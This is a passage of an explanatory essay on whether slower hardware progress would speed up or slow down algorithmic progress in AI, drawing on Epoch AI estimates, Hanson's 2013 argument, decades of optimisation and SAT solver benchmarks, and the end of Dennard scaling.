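# Would slower hardware progress speed up or slow down algorithmic progress in AI?

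## The question, the measures and the two arguments

AI systems improve, broadly, because developers train them with more computing power and find methods that use that power more efficiently. Hardware progress, in the wide sense, covers the first and includes faster chips, cheaper chips and more chips. The second is usually called algorithmic progress, which means the fall over time in the computing needed to reach a given level of performance.

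Computing and methods have both advanced quickly. The computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a page of estimates that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026. Progress in methods is harder to measure, but Epoch AI's best guess, given in a newsletter on the subject, is that each year developers need about a tenth as much computing to reach the same capability.

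Hardware progress may slow because chipmakers run into physical limits, governments restrict exports, and budgets are limited. Researchers who cannot get more chips might then work harder on algorithms that need fewer of them, which would speed up algorithmic progress. But finding better algorithms might itself take a lot of computing, in which case slower hardware progress would slow algorithmic progress too.

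### Counting progress in methods

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train one model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match its performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain.

Say a lab trains a model with 10^24 FLOP this year. Next year it has 4 × 10^24 FLOP and a better method, with a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Its effective compute is then 3 × 4 × 10^24, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. With the old method, the lab would have needed twelve times this year's compute to get the same model. It could also use the better method to rebuild this year's model with a third of the compute.

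A small team can test this for a single method. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* trained a scaled-down copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, with and without each improvement. The copy had about 165 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. The paper then worked out how much extra computing the version without the improvement needed to predict text as well as the version with it.

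Algorithmic progress is harder to measure across a whole field. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) compares the extra computing that 2020 methods need to match 2024 results with the computing that 2024 methods save in matching 2020 results. These amounts are equal only if a method helps equally at every model size, though people tend to treat them as one number. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that their gains grow with training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in computing, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds a choice between tracking how much less computing a fixed capability needs and how much more capability a fixed amount of computing gives.

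Most measurements of algorithmic progress also include gains from better training data, which Epoch AI suspects account for a large part of the total. In the same newsletter, Epoch AI collects published estimates for pre-training, the main phase in which a language model learns from text, and these range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Its own best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. A change from, say, 3× to 2× a year would be too small to detect in such field-wide estimates, so only cases with much more precise measurements can settle the question.

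### Three kinds of hardware slowdown

Slower hardware progress can mean that individual chips stop getting faster, that price-performance (the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys) stalls, or that the total supply of computing grows more slowly. Supply growth can slow because factories cannot make enough chips, buyers run out of money or electricity, or a government blocks sales.

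These can change independently. If a new chip is no faster than the old one but costs half as much, a lab can do twice as much computation for the same money, provided the work can be split across many chips. And if neither speed nor price improves, a lab with rising revenue can buy more chips.

This happened from 2023 to the middle of 2024. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by only about 6% a year, while quarterly spending in its data grew from about $3.8 billion to $26.9 billion in constant 2025 dollars. Together, these changes meant buyers got roughly seven and a half times as much computing power per quarter at the end as at the start. That growth makes the period a poor natural test of how algorithmic progress responds when hardware stalls.

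Higher spending also accounts for most of the longer-run growth in training compute. *Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5× a year and performance per dollar about 1.49× a year. The product is about 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute, though the series cover somewhat different years. Taken at face value, this means that if price-performance stopped improving and spending kept growing at the same rate, growth in training compute would fall from about 5× to 3.5× a year. Epoch AI found a similar split in a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, with performance growing 2.5× a year and hardware costs doubling each year.

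Growth in total supply has already slowed by one measure. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. These sales add to the total stock of AI computing power, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, so a researcher with a constant share of the stock would still have far more computing power every year. Shares also change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A claim that hardware progress has slowed is therefore unclear unless it specifies which hardware and for whom.

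### The scarcity argument

When chips are plentiful, a team will often buy more of them before it pays engineers to save computation. Known techniques for saving it go unused because they take more effort than they are worth. When computing is scarce, those techniques become worth adopting and new ones become worth looking for. Economists call this induced innovation, the general idea that scarcity of an input leads people to invent ways of using less of it. The idea also applies to chip design. If general-purpose chips stop improving, buyers have more reason to pay for specialised hardware, meaning chips for a narrow class of calculations such as those of neural networks.

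CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, based a report on this reasoning when a model from 2020 was still among the largest. CSET predicted that computing for AI could not keep growing at the pace of the 2010s, because of the cost of training, the limited supply of chips, and the difficulty of coordinating very many processors. It expected that researchers would have to turn partly towards efficient algorithms, better hardware designs and methods for particular applications, but that these would not fully make up for the slower growth in computing.

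The forecast of a slowdown looks wrong so far. By CSET's comparison, the large 2020 model used 600,000 times as much computing as the model that made deep learning popular in 2012, which means growth of about 5.3× a year. Epoch AI puts growth since 2020 at 5× a year. So the predicted turn to efficiency has not been tested at the frontier, at least not through the cause CSET had in mind.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026) makes the argument again in a narrower form. It suggests that a shortage may lead AI companies to put more work into serving models (running finished models for customers) efficiently.

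Scarcity can work like this only if hardware and methods are substitutes, meaning that more of one can make up for less of the other. AI Impacts' *Research topic*, an outline of forecasting questions by a group that studies the future of AI, calls this a natural model because many tasks seem to be achievable with either poor software on a lot of hardware or good software on less. It says the extent of this is unclear. However, good software may replace hardware once it exists but still take a lot of hardware to invent.

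### The experiment argument

Most ideas for improving a neural network fail, and theory rarely shows in advance which ones will, so researchers train models and compare them. Experimental compute, the computing a lab uses to try out ideas, therefore limits how many ideas the lab can test and how large the tests can be. On this view, hardware and research talent are complements, and adding talented researchers cannot make up for a lack of hardware because they end up waiting for results.

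The idea already appears in *Intelligence explosion analysis draft*, an early text on machine intelligence, which lists wider experimentation in algorithm design among the things that cheap computing makes possible. It is also a standard objection to the theory that AI could improve itself at runaway speed through software alone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics often focus on hardware limits. Labs do seem to use much of their computing for work other than their finished products. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went neither to serving models nor to final training runs.

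None of this requires algorithmic progress to slow as much as hardware progress does. Researchers with less computing power can choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* guesses that a fivefold cut in computing power, with the same researchers, would roughly halve the rate of algorithmic progress. That corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.43, meaning that 1 percent less computing power would slow algorithmic progress by about 0.43 percent. This figure is one person's guess, but data could in principle settle the dispute if it is stated as an elasticity.

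Both effects can operate at once, and whether algorithmic progress speeds up or slows down then depends on which is larger. The answer may also depend on the time horizon. A sudden hardware shortage could bring quick efficiency gains as teams adopt tricks they had ignored, while the harm from running fewer experiments would only show later, when fewer new ideas emerge.

### Hanson's coincidence

In a 2013 blog post, *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, the economist Robin Hanson asked why two very different industries improve at such similar rates. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, which almost nothing else useful has done. Algorithms seemed to have improved at a rate well within a factor of two of hardware's. Huge companies make hardware, with tight coordination and internal research, while algorithms, in Hanson's picture, come from many small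 artisans who watch and copy one another.

Much of the evidence came from a draft of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a survey of fields such as chess, Go, factoring and physics simulation. Grace found gains from algorithms roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. Hanson quotes some more extreme cases. For sparse linear systems, which are common in scientific computing, hardware contributed four orders of magnitude of improvement over 25 years and software contributed six. For simulations of many bodies under gravity or similar forces, hardware contributed seven orders of magnitude over 30 years and software contributed ten.

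Hanson assumed a common cause and went through the candidates:

- Both technologies are digital, which allows for unusually formal reasoning. But many other digital technologies grow far more slowly.
- Better software tools speed up the work of hardware and algorithm experts alike. Hanson replied that descriptions of the two fields do not give such tools much weight.
- Algorithms drive hardware, because each new generation of chips depends on them. Hanson had not heard the story told that way.
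- Hardware drives algorithms. There are always plenty of decent ideas around, most of them too expensive to explore, and each improvement in hardware brings more of them within reach. This was the explanation that Hanson preferred.

Gains in serial hardware, which carries out steps one after another, had slowed by 2013, while gains in parallel hardware had not. Hanson's argument therefore predicts that algorithms for serial machines should improve more slowly, while parallel ones should keep improving. When parallel hardware also slows, which Hanson expected once the need to limit power use forced a change in how computers work, progress in parallel algorithms should slow by a comparable amount. Hanson also concluded that governments do better to subsidise hardware research than algorithm research, and thought huge gains from self-improving algorithms less likely.

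In a note added on 5 June, Hanson suggests a second way that better hardware could lead to better algorithms. People may already know the better methods but be unable to use them on small machines. Some algorithms have a large fixed overhead and are worth using only on big problems, so some of the progress could consist of switching to them as machines grow.

A hardware slowdown would affect algorithmic progress differently through the two routes. If researchers can't run enough experiments, progress depends on the total computing they can spread over many trials. If known methods need bigger machines, the size of the largest runs is the limit, and a lab could run any number of small experiments without getting past it.

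Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* discusses Hanson's point that algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates. It considers three sources of algorithmic progress, which are theoretical insight, insights that only larger scale makes usable, and experiments. Either of the last two would explain why the rates match, but theoretical insight alone would not. The article recommends only tentative belief in this explanation, which seems right. Two steady upward trends can match for many reasons, including a cause outside both, and Hanson dismissed the rival explanations mostly because of what people in the field had said. One reader commented on his post that chip design does rely on algorithms, both to lay out circuits and to check them. Grace also warns that the problems people report on may be those where algorithms did unusually well. Hanson's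 post is more useful for its prediction that algorithmic progress will slow after hardware progress does, because that can be tested.

### Rate, share and direction

People who say that algorithms "matter more" when hardware progress slows may be referring to the rate of algorithmic progress (how fast methods improve), its share (how much of all progress comes from methods), or the direction of research (what researchers choose to work on).

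The rate of algorithmic progress and its share of total progress can move in opposite directions. Suppose training compute grows 4× a year and methods improve 3× a year, so effective compute grows 12× a year. Because the gains multiply, the share due to methods is calculated with logarithms, as log 3 divided by log 12, or 44%. The table shows what could happen to algorithmic progress if growth in training compute then fell to 2× a year.

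| Case | Compute growth | Algorithmic gain | Growth in effective compute | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4× | 3× | 12× | 44% |
| Methods slow too | 2× | 2× | 4× | 50% |
| Methods carry on as before | 2× | 3× | 6× | 61% |
| Methods speed up | 2× | 4× | 8× | 67% |
| Methods make up the whole loss | 2× | 6× | 12× | 72% |

The share rises in every row after the first, including the one where algorithmic progress slows. In this example, it would rise as long as the algorithmic gain stayed above about 1.73× a year. A growing share therefore isn't evidence of whether scarcity sped up algorithmic progress.

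Shares can also mislead because they may understate what hardware contributed. A common method divides the credit between hardware and algorithms by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines. One objection in the online discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* is that this method counts only how much hardware sped up the finished algorithm, although faster computers also helped people find it. On that view, a 50% share for hardware is only a loose lower bound on its contribution, and losing the hardware could remove more than half the progress.

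The direction of algorithmic research is easier to observe than its rate of progress, but a change in direction doesn't establish a change in rate. If a lab short of chips publishes five papers on saving memory, scarcity has plainly affected what it works on. The papers don't show whether its methods are improving faster than they would have with plenty of chips. And if a shortage led researchers to work on efficient serving instead of efficient training, algorithmic progress as usually measured, by training compute, could slow while work on efficiency increased.

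### What would count as evidence

In the ideal case, hardware progress would slow for reasons unrelated to the state of the algorithms, the methods alone would be measured on the same tasks before and after, and there would be a comparable group whose hardware progress did not slow. Nobody has a case that meets all these conditions. AI Impacts proposed looking for applications where the hardware stayed constant for a while and then jumped, but expected such cases to be hard to find and interpret. It rated the value of this search at 4 out of 10, and that of asking researchers at 7. It also suggested checking whether overall progress stays proportional to hardware progress as the rate of hardware progress varies, which would be suggestive evidence.

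Spending is the confounder most likely to spoil a recent case. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A bad year for chip prices barely affects a lab whose spending is growing that fast. Causation can also run from algorithms to hardware. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that better methods make computing more worth buying. In that case, fast algorithmic progress and fast hardware growth would appear together even if hardware did nothing for research.

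Headcount is nearly as hard to account for. If a field doubles its researchers just as its machines stop improving, overall progress may hold steady while progress per researcher falls. Such inputs are hard to measure even in small fields. Grace points out that we may know a chess program belongs to one person without knowing how much time they spent on it, or how much of the insight came from a wider community. A mature field may also slow down in the same decade as its hardware simply because people found the easy improvements first.

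Borrowing is the confounder that most exaggerates the evidence for the scarcity argument. A team with few chips can read the papers of teams with many, copy what worked and skip the failed experiments that others have already run. Its methods may then improve very fast on very little hardware. To conclude that the shortage caused this progress, one would have to show that the team found things the well-supplied labs had not, or that it would have improved as fast if those labs had also been short of chips.

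## Optimisation and logic solvers, 1988 to 2020

Solvers are programs that search for the answer to a precisely stated mathematical problem. They have little to do with neural networks, but they provide the longest clean record of algorithmic progress measured separately from hardware progress. The record also covers the mid-2000s, when individual processors began to speed up more slowly. In this section, hardware progress means faster processors, mostly faster individual processors.

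A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity, such as cost, where the quantity is a weighted sum of variables and each constraint limits such a sum. An early example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. George Dantzig's simplex algorithm of 1947 moves along the edges of the region of permitted answers, while barrier methods, which became practical after 1984, move through its interior. In a mixed-integer program, some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories to open. The solver first solves the linear program without that requirement. If one of those variables comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem in two and repeats, which can produce millions of subproblems. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for an assignment of true or false to each variable that makes the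 formula true.

Companies sell optimisation solvers in numbered versions, so old and new versions can be compared on the same machine and the same problems. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, gives an example with 401,640 constraints, run on a 2 GHz Pentium 4. The 1988 version of the CPLEX solver took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. The whole 43,500-fold gain came from the software, since the machine was the same.

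Robert Bixby founded the company behind CPLEX and later ran its rival Gurobi. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this gave him an incentive to show a lot of progress.

### Linear programming

Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports that between 1988 and 2004 algorithms for linear programs became about 3,300 times faster and machines about 1,600 times faster. Over 16 years that gives:

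- algorithms: 3,300^(1/16) ≈ 1.66, or 66% a year
- hardware: 1,600^(1/16) ≈ 1.59, or 59% a year

For the following period the best source is Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They took the fastest result from a group of solvers dating from 2000 to 2003 and compared it with the fastest from a group dating from 2017 to 2020, on the same modern PC. On the 56 linear programs that both groups could finish within a day, the new solvers were about nine times faster. To measure hardware, they ran unchanged old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern PC, which was about 20 times faster. Over 20 years:

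- algorithms: 9^(1/20) ≈ 1.12, or 12% a year
- hardware: 20^(1/20) ≈ 1.16, or 16% a year

Both rates fell a long way and by similar amounts, as the experiment argument predicts, but the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Bixby starts from one simplex method and ends with the best of three methods, so the switch to a better method counts as progress. Koch and colleagues compare the best old solvers with the best new ones. They also let the new solvers use up to eight processor cores, which most of the old code could not do, so some of the algorithmic gain they measure depends on newer hardware.

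The timing also complicates any link to hardware, because progress on ordinary models seems to have slowed before the hardware did. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier result of Bixby's that the average speed-up over 677 linear programs was only 2.3-fold from 1997 to 2001, or about 23% a year, while processors were still improving quickly. The speed-up was over 20-fold for models with more than 500,000 rows, so the slowdown was not general.

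Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, finds no significant algorithmic improvement between 2004 and about 2015, and then a roughly threefold gain for simplex methods on large models in seven years. That gain, equivalent to 17% a year, was well below the earlier rate, but it was a recovery, and it happened without a return to rapidly improving processors.

### Mixed-integer programming

The measured speed-up of solvers depends heavily on how it is calculated. In late 2007 Bixby ran twelve CPLEX versions on 1,892 real-world models, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per run. Bixby multiplied together the average speed-ups from each version to the next, which gave a total of more than 29,000-fold for 1991 to 2007. The same method gives another 38.6-fold for Gurobi's versions from 2009 to 2015.

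Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the first and last of these CPLEX versions directly and found an average speed-up of 67.9-fold. The gap between 67.9 and 29,000 comes largely from problems that the old version could not finish. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% of Lodi's models within the time limit, and a direct comparison counts the rest as if they had finished at the limit, so the 67.9 figure is surely too low. Multiplying the speed-ups from each step avoids some of this problem, but each step uses a different set of models. The 29,000 figure is therefore a projection that nobody could observe on any one set, and it's hard to say how far to trust it.

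The table lists the methods separately. The rows for 1997 to 2002 and 2002 to 2012 come from two other CPLEX studies that Koch and colleagues cite.

| Problems | Period | Method | Algorithm gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1988–2004 | One method against best of three | 3,300× | 1.66× |
| Linear | 2001–2020 | Best against best | 9× | 1.12× |
| Mixed-integer | 1991–2007 | Steps multiplied | 29,530× | 1.90× |
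| Mixed-integer | 2009–2015 | Steps multiplied | 38.6× | 1.84× |
| Mixed-integer | 1997–2002 | Direct | 12× | 1.64× |
| Mixed-integer | 2002–2012 | Direct | 4.71× | 1.17× |
| Mixed-integer | 2001–2020 | Direct, best against best | 50× | 1.22× |

When the speedups from each step are multiplied together, mixed-integer solvers improved at almost the same rate after processor progress slowed. The direct CPLEX comparisons instead show a sharp fall in the rate of improvement, from 64% to 17% a year. Much of that fall is because the earlier period includes CPLEX 6.5, a single 1998 release that was more than ten times faster than the version before it.

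The 50-fold figure from Koch and colleagues also leaves out the most impressive gains, because it covers only problems that both groups of solvers could finish. A standard benchmark of 240 problems included 149 that no old solver could finish within 24 hours on the modern PC, while the new solvers took 104 seconds on average. If each unfinished run is counted as taking the full time limit, the speed-up on that benchmark is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit, or 20% and 34% a year.

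A single number could not support my reading that mixed-integer progress "held", but no measure shows it stopping, and none gives good evidence that it sped up.

### Old solvers on new machines

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared software progress with hardware progress. They ran three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 server. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many they solved, including in the two control cases.

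| Solvers | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2003, best single solver | 73 | 93 |
| 1996–2003, all three combined | 87 | 124 |
| 2016–2019, best single solver | 106 | 195 |
| 2016–2019, all three combined | 124 | 198 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine when solvers were compared individually, but the combined teams tied at 124 problems. The result for new software on the new machine, in the bottom right corner, matters more here. From a baseline of 87 problems, new software or new hardware alone adds 37, while both together add 111, more than the sum of the separate gains. Counts of solved problems are a crude measure, but the pattern suggests that newer methods benefit more from a fast machine than older ones do.

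The results for individual solvers support the same conclusion. MapleSat19 was the best of the new solvers on the 2019 machine but the worst of them on the 1999 machine, where it solved 77 problems and Glucose solved 106. Fichte and colleagues aren't sure why, but one reason they suspect is that its developers tuned it closely to modern hardware. If so, some apparent algorithmic progress is progress in using particular machines. The researchers also had to choose problems that old solvers and old computers could handle, and they tested no parallel solvers, so the tie at 124 doesn't establish how hardware and software progress compare in general.

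### Chess, Go and textbook algorithms

Grace provides a rougher check over a wider range. In SAT competitions that used the same hardware in 2007 and 2009, the best time on industrial and handcrafted problems fell by about 13% a year. From 2009 to 2011 it fell by 36% a year, though on newer machines. Grace's finding that some mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every year rests on Bixby's tests, so it doesn't independently support them.

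Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. (Elo is a rating scale on which a player with a 100-point lead wins about 65% of the time.) Go programs gained about one stone, the unit of handicap, a year over three decades. Grace attributes about half of the gain in each game to hardware, based on tests of how much stronger the same program becomes on a faster machine, though the chess estimates are very noisy. In Go, each doubling of computation added around 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels.

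These records can't show what effect slower processors had. Almost all the progress in chess after 2006 came in one jump in 2008, when a new program arrived, and one rating list changed its hardware at the same time. AI Impacts also warns that its summary of these findings leaves out everything since 2013.

Famous solvers may be unusual. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this problem by collecting every family of algorithms that 57 textbooks treated as important. They found 113 families, each a set of methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

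About half of the families barely improved at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The typical family depended on problem size:

| Size of the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that beat hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand items | 6% | 18% |
| One million items | 15% | 30% |
| One billion items | 28% | 43% |

The hardware baseline is a processor benchmark covering 1978 to 2017. So Hanson's coincidence seems to result partly from which fields people chose to measure.

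### What a split between hardware and software leaves out

In his 2015 slides, Bixby compares running the latest mixed-integer solver on a 1991 machine with running a 1991 solver on the latest machine. The first option is about 400 times faster. But faster machines helped people develop the latest solver, so the comparison doesn't show that a hardware freeze in 1991 would have done little harm.

The commenter who raised this objection in the online discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* doubts that the same AI systems would still have arrived, only half as fast, if computers had stopped improving in 2011. The commenter thinks most of the clever ideas would never have happened, because researchers would have spent their time on small hand-made tweaks, and good ideas tested only at a tiny scale would have convinced nobody.

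A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Koch and colleagues put the total gain for mixed-integer problems at about 1,000-fold, with a 20-fold gain from hardware and a 50-fold gain from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, hardware's share is log 20 / log 1,000, or 43%. If developers without faster machines would have found only two thirds of the algorithmic gain on that scale, algorithms would have improved 14-fold instead of 50-fold. The lack of hardware progress would then have removed 62% of the total gain, rather than 43%.

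Nobody has measured the real fraction for solvers, but Bixby's history gives reasons to think it is above zero. A computer with only tape storage forced one early mixed-integer program to search in a very inefficient order. IBM's 360 computers later let developers try methods that had been unworkable on earlier machines. Testing also takes a lot of computing. Running twelve versions of a solver on 1,892 models, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per run, could take up to 21.6 years on a single machine. Developers have to run tests of this general kind to learn whether a new trick helps on average. Grace quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun on a similar case in neural networks, the winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. A very efficient program for graphics chips let the team train a model in about a week and spend eight months trying out tricks.

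The big jump in solver speed in 1998 suggests the opposite. Mathematicians had been publishing relevant theory for thirty years, and research teams had shown in 1983 and 1987 that some of it worked on real problems, but commercial solvers still used methods from the 1970s. CPLEX 6.5 was so much faster because its developers worked through this backlog, and Bixby doesn't credit new hardware for the gain. A field with a stock of unused ideas can evidently keep improving for some time without more computing power for experiments.

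### Slower processors or fewer ideas?

Progress in linear programming may have slowed because people had already found most of the good ideas. Koch and colleagues report that each new idea in the field now helps a smaller share of problems, and that theoretical progress on linear programs has been limited. Sherry and Thompson find that algorithm discovery peaked in the 1970s, long before processors slowed. Researchers found 23 new algorithm families that decade and improved 34% of the existing ones, and both rates fell in later decades despite faster processors. Some of the algorithms were already as good as theory allows, and researchers may have moved to approximate methods, which the study excludes.

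Still, specialists have underestimated the room for improvement before. In the mid-1980s, many thought linear programming software was about as good as it could get, just before the 3,300-fold improvement.

The best evidence I can see is the contrast between linear and mixed-integer programming solvers. They ran on the same processors and often came from the same companies, yet linear solvers stalled for a decade after 2004 while mixed-integer solvers kept improving. Slower hardware progress alone can't explain that difference. Greater effort might explain part of it. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* describes fiercer competition between solver makers in the 2010s and the entry of several Chinese companies from 2019. More people working on the harder mixed-integer problems could have hidden a loss of algorithmic progress caused by slower hardware progress.

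Hanson predicted that progress would slow for serial algorithms but not for parallel ones. Linear programming fits this fairly well up to about 2015. Simplex methods, which are very hard to spread over many cores, stopped improving, while barrier methods, which run well in parallel, increasingly outperformed them on large problems. The later revival of simplex and the progress in mixed-integer programming don't fit the prediction. Much of the work in mixed-integer programming went into avoiding subproblems instead of processing more of them at once. Of 339 test problems, the old solvers solved two without splitting them into subproblems, and the new ones solved 25. Serial SAT solvers also kept improving. On the 2019 machine, the best solver from 2003 or earlier solved 93 of the 200 problems, one from 2008 solved 178 and one from 2019 solved 195, which left little room to measure further improvement.

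A deeper problem with this evidence is that the computing available for experiments could keep growing after improvements in single processors slowed. A serial solver runs on one core, but its developers can test it on hundreds of problems at once, using as many machines as they can afford. Bixby used a bank of them. The solver record is therefore very weak evidence about the effects of an overall shortage of computing. Sherry and Thompson's work doesn't help either, because they don't count a parallel version of an existing algorithm as an improvement.

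The part of the prediction about parallel computing has since had some support. In 2020 Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics chips. These chips suit dense blocks of numbers, while solvers work mostly with tables that are mostly zeros. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists the effective use of graphics chips on linear programs among the field's continuing sources of progress.

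## The end of faster single processors and the turn to specialised chips

The slowdown in single processors midway through the solver record has a physical cause. A processor is made of transistors, tiny switches that use energy each time they turn on or off. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that smaller transistors need proportionally less power, a relationship called Dennard scaling. For about thirty years it let chipmakers raise speeds without a matching rise in heat. In this section, hardware progress first means improvements in the speed of one processor core, and later improvements in the price-performance of chips.

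The power that a transistor uses is roughly its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage times the number of switches per second. Suppose a new generation shrinks every dimension to 0.7 of its old length:

- capacitance and voltage each fall to 0.7 of their old values
- switching speed rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43
- power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 ≈ 0.49
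- area per transistor falls to 0.7² = 0.49

Each transistor's power use falls in proportion to its area, so a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before, even though it holds twice as many transistors and each is 43% faster.

This stopped working around 2005. Chipmakers could not keep lowering the voltage, because at low voltages a transistor leaks current even when it is off. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink halves each transistor's area without reducing its power use, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Chipmakers largely stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several cores on one chip.

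*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) cites a standard benchmark on which performance grew 52% a year from 1985 to 2005 and 22% a year afterwards. Growth in performance per dollar slowed more sharply. A US government price index for processors implies gains of 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013.

That index covers general-purpose processors. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) also counts new types of chip and cloud computing, and finds that the cost of computation kept falling at its long-run pace until the mid-2010s. So buyers who could move their work to other hardware avoided the slowdown for about a decade.

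### Speed left in the software

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that as miniaturisation ends, further gains will have to come from software, algorithms and hardware design. Its main example is performance engineering, which means rewriting a program to make better use of the machine it runs on. Schardl, one of the co-authors, works through a version of this example in nine stages in *Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk* (2024), multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers on an 18-core server.

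| Version | Running time | Gain over the row above | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 s | – | 1× |
| Java | 2,387 s | 8.8× | 9× |
| C | 1,156 s | 2.1× | 18× |
| C with the loops reordered | 178 s | 6.5× | 118× |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 s | 3.3× | 385× |
| Work spread over 18 cores | 3.04 s | 18× | 6,921× |
| Divide and conquer | 1.30 s | 2.3× | 16,197× |
| Automatic vector instructions | 0.70 s | 1.9× | 30,272× |
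| Hand-written vector instructions | 0.39 s | 1.8× | 53,292× |

Python is slow because another program interprets each instruction as the code runs. A C compiler translates everything into machine instructions beforehand, and Java falls in between. The next gain comes from reordering the multiplication's three loops. In the original order, the processor jumps around in memory and often waits for data. The new order lets it read neighbouring numbers one after another, which cuts the share of reads that miss the cache (a small, fast memory next to the cores) from 7.7% to 1.0%.

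Divide and conquer repeatedly splits the tables into quarters until the pieces fit in the cache, where their data can be reused. Computing one full row of the answer, which is 4,096 numbers, takes about 16.8 million memory accesses, while computing a 64 by 64 block, which has the same number of entries, takes about 528,000. The last step uses vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once.

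Every version does the same 137 billion or so multiplications and additions, but the share of the machine's peak speed in use rises from 0.001% to 42%. A measure of algorithmic progress that counts FLOP would therefore show no progress, even though a researcher with the fast version could run tens of thousands of tests in the time one test used to take.

People who train neural networks can no longer get a 53,000-fold gain, though, because chip companies already supply tuned libraries for this kind of work. Intel's library does the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds. The remaining gains for AI are much smaller. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, reports that software alone made existing Nvidia chips up to 2.5 times faster at training benchmarks over two and a half years, which is 44% a year on the most favourable benchmark.

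### Why programmers had not taken the gains

When hardware improves quickly, programmers can get a faster program just by waiting. If processors get 52% faster each year, a program doubles in speed in about 20 months with no changes to its code, and a rewrite that makes it ten times faster saves five and a half years of waiting. At 22% a year, the same rewrite saves eleven and a half years. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* makes the general point that steady doubling had left less incentive to try other kinds of improvement.

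According to lecture slides from MIT, performance engineering was once common because early computers were so limited. The Apple II of 1977 had 48 kilobytes of memory, and many programs of that era would not fit without heavy tuning. This is consistent with the scarcity argument, though it is a recollection from a course that teaches performance engineering.

It is harder to show that programmers put more effort into making software faster again after 2005. The matrix example shows how much faster code could run, but not how many programmers tried to speed theirs up. Tuned code takes longer to write and is harder to move to another machine, and for most programs a programmer's time still costs more than the computer's. Leiserson and colleagues themselves expect the gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

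Work of this kind also needs experiments, but they take little compute. Schardl finds the best block size by trying six, with running times from 1.74 to 6.74 seconds. A lab short of chips could run thousands of such tests, but it would have much more trouble testing a new training method whose benefit appears only in large models.

### When a specialised chip pays

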